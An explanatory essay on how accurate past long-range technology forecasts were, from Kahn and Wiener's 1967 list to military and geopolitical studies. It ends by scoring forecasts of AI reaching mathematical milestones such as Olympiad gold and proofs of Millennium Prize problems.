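Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, re-examined the study in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), which lists "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" among the four best-rated forecasts. Satellites were already relaying television between ground stations in 1967, so this forecast extended an existing technology by one step. The four worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation for months or years, which nobody had achieved by 2000.

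The judges agreed least about vague items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Whether that came true depends on how new a technique has to be, and so on whether an aerobics class, for example, counts.

Another of Kahn and Wiener's worst-rated forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The United States had already shown that this could be done by blasting a crater about 100 metres deep in 1962, but it later gave up the idea, largely because of fallout and public opposition.

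### How sure were Kahn and Wiener?

A success rate of 45% could be good or bad, depending on how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each innovation, some responsible expert would argue that it was very likely by 2000. They added that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90–95% of the list would come true.

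He bases this on the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, each must have had a probability above 83%.

Suppose they gave each of the 100 forecasts 90%, and 45 came true. Their Brier score would be:

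0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65% to 90%. Even at 65%, the score would be about 0.29, still worse than 0.25.

Kahn and Wiener might have objected to having their forecasts scored, because they wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. However, Muehlhauser notes that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

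### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a much higher success rate. Kott and Perconti, both senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s of what military technology would exist by 2020, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided". The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel by an intelligence officer.

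Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology scored 1 if, by 2020, any developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. The armed forces didn't have to adopt it widely, because that can depend on whether a war breaks out. The average score was 0.76.

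Forecasts about information did best, as in Albright's study. The 38 statements about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons for hitting targets in direct view averaged only 0.50. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious.

They also report a figure of 89%, but it uses a weaker standard, which a technology can meet for decades without ever working. Under this standard, a forecast was correct if its subject had seen significant progress and was still attracting research funding, whether or not the technology existed.

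### Did it happen when they said it would?

Kott and Perconti's test allows a technology to arrive at any time before the deadline. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter test of timing. An event could miss its predicted date by at most 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

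Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of past forecasts from Mullins and her team and chose the documents, which included reports by the United Nations, NASA and RAND as well as *The Year 2000*. The team extracted 769 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. They then searched published sources to find out whether and when each event had happened. They could establish this for 435 forecasts, of which 152, or 35%, were successes. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and about 19% for economic ones.

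Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the difference could be due to that study's questions or experts rather than to the forecasting method.

Mullins estimates that random guesses about dates would succeed 21% of the time, and concludes that every method did better than guessing. The statistics don't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded less than 21% of the time. The statistical test failed to show that experts were worse than guessing, but that isn't evidence that they were better. Muehlhauser also doesn't find the 21% estimate convincing.

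The report also concludes that forecasters were as likely to predict events too late as too early, but this covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. Forecasts of events that still haven't happened have no timing error to measure, although they may be the most overoptimistic. Forecasters therefore probably predicted events too early more often than too late.

Mullins also worked on an earlier study of technology forecasts, by Fye and colleagues (2013), which used the same 30% rule. They found that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones. In the 2018 report, by contrast, the success rate was similar at all distances: 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

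The choice of documents probably explains much of the disagreement. In the 2018 report, 19 of the 28 forecasts from NASA's *Outlook for Space* were successes, compared with 11 of the 61 from the RAND study. A few more documents like either one would change the overall rate considerably.

Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast can be wrong by three years and still count as correct, and a 30-year forecast can be wrong by nine. If forecasters' errors tripled over that distance, their success rate would stay the same, so a constant rate doesn't mean that distant dates are as easy to predict as near ones.

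### Why the percentages can't be compared

The table shows how much the four studies differ.

| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Eight experts' average rating is "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology, 20–30 years ahead | Ten Army scientists judge that a working system exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |
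| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts at various distances | Event happens within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects, at least ten years ahead | The same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range | 35% |

Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a new kind of drone for 2020, and an army began using it in 2008. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast their highest score, but it would fail under the 30% rule, which would require the drone to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

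#### Vague wording

Researchers also differ in which forecasts they exclude. Albright's judges rated all 100 items, including vague ones such as the one about physical fitness. Kott and Perconti dropped statements they considered too vague, and Mullins left out more than 300 forecasts for lack of time or evidence. Nobody knows whether the excluded forecasts were easier or harder than the ones that remained.

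People who judge a vague forecast know what happened afterwards, which can affect how they read it. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. A reader today naturally thinks of the internet, which had thousands of users in one decade and billions in another, so the forecast could be on time or much too early depending on what "wide" means. Another 1964 forecast was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. The bazooka had met that description since 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

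People grading the same forecaster can reach very different results. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The programmer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of predictions that an article had cited in support of that figure, and found that 7% were accurate. Luu mainly objects that Kurzweil expects exponential growth almost everywhere and makes the evidence fit that expectation.

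#### Missing probabilities

Most of the forecasters never stated how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Where they did express doubt, researchers sometimes had to remove it. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "it is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" into "X will be available", even though one of their sources, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, had discussed his uncertainty at length. A forecaster who thought something had a 30% chance could therefore get full credit if it happened and none if it didn't.

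#### Easy forecasts

The military list includes the statement "computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which few people in the 1990s would have doubted. Easy items like this can raise a success rate quickly. If a forecaster gets 40% of 50 difficult predictions right and adds 50 near-certainties, the overall success rate rises to about 70%.

Researchers could correct for this if they knew what other informed people expected at the time. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked a group of experts how likely each of Kahn and Wiener's predicted innovations was. Without those estimates, we can't tell whether 45% was a good result.

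#### Inventions that nobody listed

These percentages all exclude important inventions that the forecasters failed to predict. If 45 of 100 predicted innovations appear, the success rate is 45% whether the world produced 50 important innovations or 500. The list would have covered up to 90% of the important innovations in the first case and at most 9% in the second. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the difficulty of interpreting old forecasts, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may face a catastrophic surprise.

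To count the inventions that forecasters missed, people must first agree on which inventions were important and who should have predicted them. In a discussion of *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier post by Muehlhauser, one reader said that futurists had missed home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another replied that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" describes networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third pointed out that so much science fiction had been published that almost any invention would match some story.

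### Forecasts 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has avoided many of these problems by asking precise questions and collecting probabilities before the outcomes were known. His best-known studies mostly cover forecasts of up to five years, but he also asked a few people to forecast 25 years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored those forecasts once the 25 years had passed.

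Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that countries' borders would change or that regions would break away. Some forecasters were experts on the subject, and the others were well-educated people from outside it.

The table shows their Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

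| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate further into the future, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Some of this decline would happen to any forecaster, because the questions get harder over longer periods. Few countries change in five years, so "no" is nearly always the right answer, but more of them change over 25 years.

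The comparison with the base rate allows for this. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was still only half the base rate's. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and the experts did no better than the other forecasters.

The nuclear experts could also tell likely cases from unlikely ones. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the experts' knowledge helped because the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of borders.

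The researchers warn against reading too much into this, because the samples were small, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and the period was fairly calm. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. The forecasters were predicting which countries would acquire an existing invention, since the first atomic bomb was more than 40 years old in 1988. The study shows that some forecasts can be informative 25 years ahead, but it doesn't test whether people can foresee new inventions that early.

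### Is the record bad?

Muehlhauser's main conclusion in his Open Philanthropy review is that it's hard to learn much from old forecasts. Besides the problems of wording and missing probabilities, he notes that forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate. As far as he could find, nobody involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises went back to check the forecasts.

His colleague Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was more positive in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted to test people who hadn't become famous for being right, so he chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He asked the research firm Arb to collect predictions from their non-fiction. Arb searched about a third of it, judged whether each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty. The table covers predictions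 for at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected vehicles that travel a foot or two above the ground to become more common. Karnofsky thinks that Asimov's results look impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Overall, he calls the three "mediocre" but not "hopeless".

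These figures share some of the other studies' weaknesses. If ambiguous predictions count as failures, Asimov's rate drops from 44% to 35%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in the writer's average. The people who rated the difficulty also had to imagine what had seemed obvious decades earlier.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky agree on the facts about Kahn and Wiener, but Muehlhauser stresses that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Karnofsky thinks their overconfidence should be considered separately from whether they could make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and he believes they could. Past writers may have had less practice at expressing uncertainty in numbers.

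Both can be right. Someone who read the 1967 list and gave each item a 45% chance would have been well calibrated overall, and might have learned something about what was coming. But Karnofsky's judgement that the predictions were difficult is an impression, since nobody measured what other people expected. The evidence for overconfidence is firmer because it only requires comparing what Kahn and Wiener expected with what happened.

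In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression was that futurists were far better at predicting what would be feasible than when it would arrive, how it would affect society or which products people would buy. Cases such as Tsiolkovsky's rocket fit that pattern, but the studies don't test it directly because almost all of them score feasibility and timing together.

### Would the record hold for a superintelligence?

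The forecasters in these studies generally expected human inventors to work at a familiar pace, and trend methods depend on that pace continuing. In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), Kott, who also co-wrote the military study, describes how much kinetic energy weapons could deliver per second, relative to their weight. This measure grew fairly steadily between 1300 and 2015, even though the designs ranged from bows to tanks. When one kind of weapon stopped improving, another overtook it. A forecaster could therefore have predicted what future weapons would do without knowing how they would work.

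However, the measure's doubling time changed once, from about 60 years before the 1830s to about 15 years afterwards. A forecaster in the 1830s who extended the old trend for another 60 years would have predicted a doubling, but the actual increase was about 16-fold. If a superintelligence took over most research, forecasters who rely on past trends could underestimate progress by even more.

As a partial remedy, Muehlhauser suggests looking at trends in the inputs to innovation as well as trends over time. For example, suppose a technology's performance has doubled each time human research effort doubled, or about every 18 years. If research effort grew 25-fold a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure for AI's contribution, the same relationship would predict a doubling about every 11 weeks, provided that experiments and construction kept up.

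Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of expecting an acceleration that never comes. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, medical progress would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. He thought it was already adding almost half a year annually. According to Luu, life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years annually worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and the growth wasn't speeding up.

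Past success rates could be too low or too high a guide to forecasts of a superintelligence's inventions, depending on why the old forecasts failed. A faster inventor might have delivered some of the innovations that Albright's judges marked "Not Yet", but it would not have created demand for nuclear excavation. The high scores in computing are also weak evidence that forecasts about molecular manufacturing, spacecraft or treatments for ageing would be accurate, because these are closer to the fields where fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true.

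Past forecasters' overconfidence is more likely to carry over, because people are still making the forecasts. Fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" arrived on time, even though they were forecasting the work of inventors much like themselves and the pace of research didn't suddenly change. Someone who feels 90% sure that a superintelligence would build a particular device within two years is making a harder forecast, and so far has no record of success with forecasts of that kind.

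## How well did forecasters foresee what AI would prove in mathematics?

Nobody can yet have a record of forecasting a superintelligence's inventions, and the closest substitute is the record of forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. Since 2022, forecasters have written down how likely they thought AI was to reach particular mathematical milestones. In 2025 and 2026, AI reached several of them, including a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years.

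### Olympiad gold

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours to solve six hard problems. The question was one of 172 in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade people who disagreed with them.

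AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three written tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and questions about long passages. Across the three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

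The participants did not underestimate technology in general. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across the 38 questions that FRI has resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

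### The panel's question about the Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003.

FRI asked about the other six Millennium problems in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. The panel's 339 experts include leading AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by each of three dates. The table compares the experts'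 answers with those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the paper.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that forecasters who gave high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. These forecasters also cited the Olympiad medals and the fact that proofs can be checked.

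Forecasters who gave low probabilities replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Many relied on a base rate, or how often similar events had happened before, noting that people had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years.

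Mayland explained his numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave 2% for 2027 because he read in the Clay Institute's rules that it waits at least two years after a solution is published, so somebody would have had to publish one by the end of 2025. Hassabis's statement influenced his 2030 forecast most, and Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. He also reminded himself that tasks people find very hard are sometimes easy for computers. He gave 80% for 2040 because he thought there was a pretty good chance that extremely powerful AI would exist by then.

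### Dates on Metaculus

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus mostly expected to wait longer. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is a question about when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date among 14 forecasters was December 2033. Forecasters later moved it to July 2036, then back to the middle of 2035. The groups are small, so one or two new participants could shift the date by years.

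isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, attracted 230 forecasters, who put the chance at 38% around the end of 2025. On related questions at that time, the median date for the next solution by anyone was September 2031, and for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis it was December 2059. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out.

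Other forecasts on the platform look better. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance of a solution by anyone. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance that this would happen by the end of June 2025. It didn't, so that was also a good forecast.

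### What AI proved in 2026

There were warnings before the autumn. In mid-May, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be the same distance apart (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, The Washington Post, 2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about when a calculation made of polynomials can be reversed. By then the pace of change was already troubling mathematicians, according to the headline *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

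#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with a small part of the fluid moving infinitely fast, as Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026) explains. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had found a blowup, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents worked for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* estimates that the computing would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

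#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had asked one model to attempt about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and the model averaged about three hours of computing per solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that, by one ranking, the release solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics.

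That month, OpenAI also announced a solution to a third Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory behind modern particle physics. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) reports that five leading researchers, headed by the Nobel laureate David Gross, are examining the 1,147-page solution.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, independent mathematicians reported the next day that several separate proof-checking programs had confirmed the whole proof.

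### Scoring the forecasts

One forecast came in the summer of 2026, only months before these events. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, reported that top human and AI superforecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. The post doesn't name a survey or quote the question, so the forecasters' exact criteria are unclear. If they meant a proof, the Brier score is:

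(0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90

Understanding AI reports a later forecast, in which superforecasters told FRI there was a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The table scores the main forecasts by when someone produced a proof or reached the milestone, regardless of any official ruling.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
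|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, superforecasters in 2022 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Olympiad gold, experts in 2022 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026 | 5% | Yes | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| An additional problem is solved by the end of 2026 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| Anyone solves another problem before 2028 (Metaculus) | 58% | Yes | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| AI solves a problem before July 2025 (Metaculus) | 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

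For comparison, answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The Metaculus question about a solution by anyone before 2028 has the best score among the "yes" rows. It had a later deadline than the two questions about 2026, and a proof by human mathematicians would also have counted.

### When does a solved problem count as solved?

AI may not have solved anything yet under the rules Mayland had in mind. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows a prize only if the solution has appeared in a reputable refereed publication, at least two years have passed since, and mathematicians worldwide generally accept the result. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute couldn't have awarded the prize before September 2028.

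If the panel's question depends on the prize, the answer for 2027 will therefore be "no". Mayland's 2% forecast would then get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. If the answer is "yes", the same forecast would score 0.96.

Murphy and colleagues print the question in full. Its background text mentions the $1 million prize for each problem, but its resolution criteria mention neither the prize nor a two-year wait. The question resolves to "Yes" if there are "credible reports" by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial AI assistance. Otherwise it resolves to "No". Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important and that people probably couldn't have produced it without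 AI.

Read literally, the question would resolve to "yes" if the institute stated in 2027 that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, even if it awarded no prize. But Mayland's reading could still turn out to be right in practice, because the institute might say nothing official until it decides on the prize. Under its rules, it won't respond to requests to recognise the status of a solution, and it keeps its deliberations confidential. However, its president, Martin Bridson, told the press in December 2026 that the rules date from before AI and that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge should get the money, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* FRI would have to decide whether an interview like that counts as a credible report.

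The Navier–Stokes proof raises a further difficulty because it uses an outside force that pushes on the fluid, which the official description permits. Scientific American reports that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts imagine it without such a force, and some may see the proof as a loophole. The institute decides whether a solution satisfactorily answers the official description. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The Riemann proof is a simpler case because it answers the question as mathematicians had always asked it.

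All this makes the panel's forecasts for 2027 hard to interpret. The probability of a "yes" is:

P(yes) = P(AI solves a problem in time) × P(the institute confirms it in time, given that AI solved it)

Mayland's 2% could mean a 50% chance of a solution and a 4% chance of quick confirmation, or a 4% chance of a solution and a 50% chance of quick confirmation. These are very different views of AI. Other panellists may never have read the Clay Institute's rules, so the median of 10% probably mixes answers to two questions. Mayland himself warned that a poorly defined question can lead 100 people to forecast 100 different things.

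### Naming the problem, dating the solution and foreseeing the proof

Forecasters can succeed in one of these and fail in the others.

Forecasters did best at predicting which problem AI would solve. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. He said this after the solution, so hindsight may have affected his memory, but the press had named Navier–Stokes as DeepMind's target in 2025. Hassabis also came close on the date. The year and a half he predicted ended in July 2026, two months before the solution, although it came from a rival company.

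People had long named the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone for AI. Zvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calling it the result most clearly chosen in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. But few expected it to be solved next. Around the end of 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the Yang–Mills problem to be solved in 2052, about seven years before the Riemann hypothesis.

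Forecasters did much worse on dates. Over about a year, the Metaculus date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved from 2059 to the 2040s by July 2026, then to 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Even that last date was nine years too late. Zvi notes that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Specialists did no better. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks before the announcement, and Claude itself put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%. In September the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted in a column for RTVI that most of the five remaining problems would be solved within five to ten years. He added that he would be glad to be wrong if all five were solved by New Year.

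A few people predicted that the hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. Matt Schwartz bet on it at even odds in December 2024 and won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt. In July 2026 a social media user called Myk wrote a fictional future diary in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November, one day after the real announcement. The diary also has Gödel's theorem, which mathematicians proved long ago, collapsing in February 2027. Thousands of people post predictions, so a few are bound to come close to the right date, and Myk's success is weak evidence of skill.

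Myk got the proof itself completely wrong. In the diary it fits in a tweet, while the real one would fill about 250,000 pages.

A theorem is like an invention's function, and its proof is like the design. Nobody could have forecast the full proof without finding it, just as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster couldn't describe the wheel without inventing it. But people could partly foresee the general approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a rival Navier–Stokes solution with Alpöge, said the key ideas came from two human mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. A specialist who knew their work could have guessed which approach might lead to a proof.

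Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. Alpöge's description of the proof fits the second possibility better. In a letter that Zvi reproduces, Alpöge wrote that the proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which settles an easier version of the hypothesis. He and Claude had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting. Alpöge chose the situation in the full problem that resembled this setting, and Claude then outpaced him near the end. Tao's general remark about the method was therefore much more accurate than the date he predicted.

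Even people who expected progress could be surprised by what AI proved. One result in the October release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of Riemann's function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros in a region some way to the right of this line, but the region became thinner and thinner higher up. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich had thought that AI might widen the region a bit, which would already have been a massive breakthrough. Instead, OpenAI's model found a strip with no zeros that stays the same width all the way up. A forecast that AI would improve the known region in 2026 would have come true but given little idea of the size of the improvement. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the whole hypothesis.

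### Why were the forecasts too low?

The forecasting experts Astral Codex Ten consulted disagreed about whether there was a problem to explain. Some pointed out that an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. AI's abilities also tend to improve together, so a forecaster who underestimates one will underestimate many. On this view, the low forecasts between 2022 and 2026 amount to a single mistake, and forecasters may do better in future.

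This works well for the 2022 tournament. Its participants forecast the Olympiad and the three language model tests at the same time. If they misjudged how fast language models would improve, that one error would have made all four forecasts wrong.

It works less well for what followed, because forecasters made the later predictions after they had seen the earlier results. The superforecasters who gave 5% in the summer of 2026 already knew about the Olympiad medals, and those who gave 10% to an additional Millennium problem knew about Navier–Stokes. If the forecasts in this sequence were well calibrated, the chance that all three events would happen was:

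0.023 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.000115, or about 1 in 8,700

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, though it normally isn't for related events, because each later forecast should already have taken the earlier outcomes into account. The figure still exaggerates the failure, because the three forecasts came from different groups of people, and anyone who picks the worst misses from hundreds of forecasts can produce a tiny probability. The figure does suggest that forecasters had time to correct a shared mistake and didn't correct it enough.

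#### The trouble with base rates

Other experts told Astral Codex Ten that the method that usually wins forecasting tournaments fails for AI. Good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. In most fields, this works better than reasoning from one big idea. But in AI, forecasters may have done better by reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data.

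The Millennium forecasts show how closely people can end up following a base rate. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−0.04t)

Counting from September 2025, when the panel answered, this gives:

| By the end of | Base rate alone | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
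| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

The same formula gives about 4% for a single year, close to the 5% that superforecasters gave for 2026. The panellists may not have reasoned this way, and the agreement may be partly a coincidence. But someone who had never heard of AI could have given nearly the same answer for 2030 when asked whether anyone would solve a problem.

The base rate also depends on what a forecaster counts. Mayland preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, on average about 100 years ago. That makes one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, or less than a 1% chance that at least one of the six remaining problems is solved in any given year. The history of the problems doesn't show whether 1% or 4% is the better starting point, and neither figure includes any information about AI.

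People could go just as wrong by extrapolating trends in mathematical results. Another result in the October release concerned the fastest way to multiply two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some power, and researchers try to lower that power. Between 1990 and 2024, they lowered it from about 2.3755 to 2.3713. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25. At the earlier pace, that last reduction would have taken almost 1,000 years.

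#### Forecasts that were nearly right

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Open Philanthropy's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated other measures, including the growth of computing power.

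Forecasters predicting FrontierMath scores could extrapolate from recent scores and only had to look about a year ahead. They had no similar trend to extend for the Millennium problems, because AI had solved none of them until September 2026. A forecaster could correctly predict a FrontierMath score of 40% and still have no way to convert it into a probability that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

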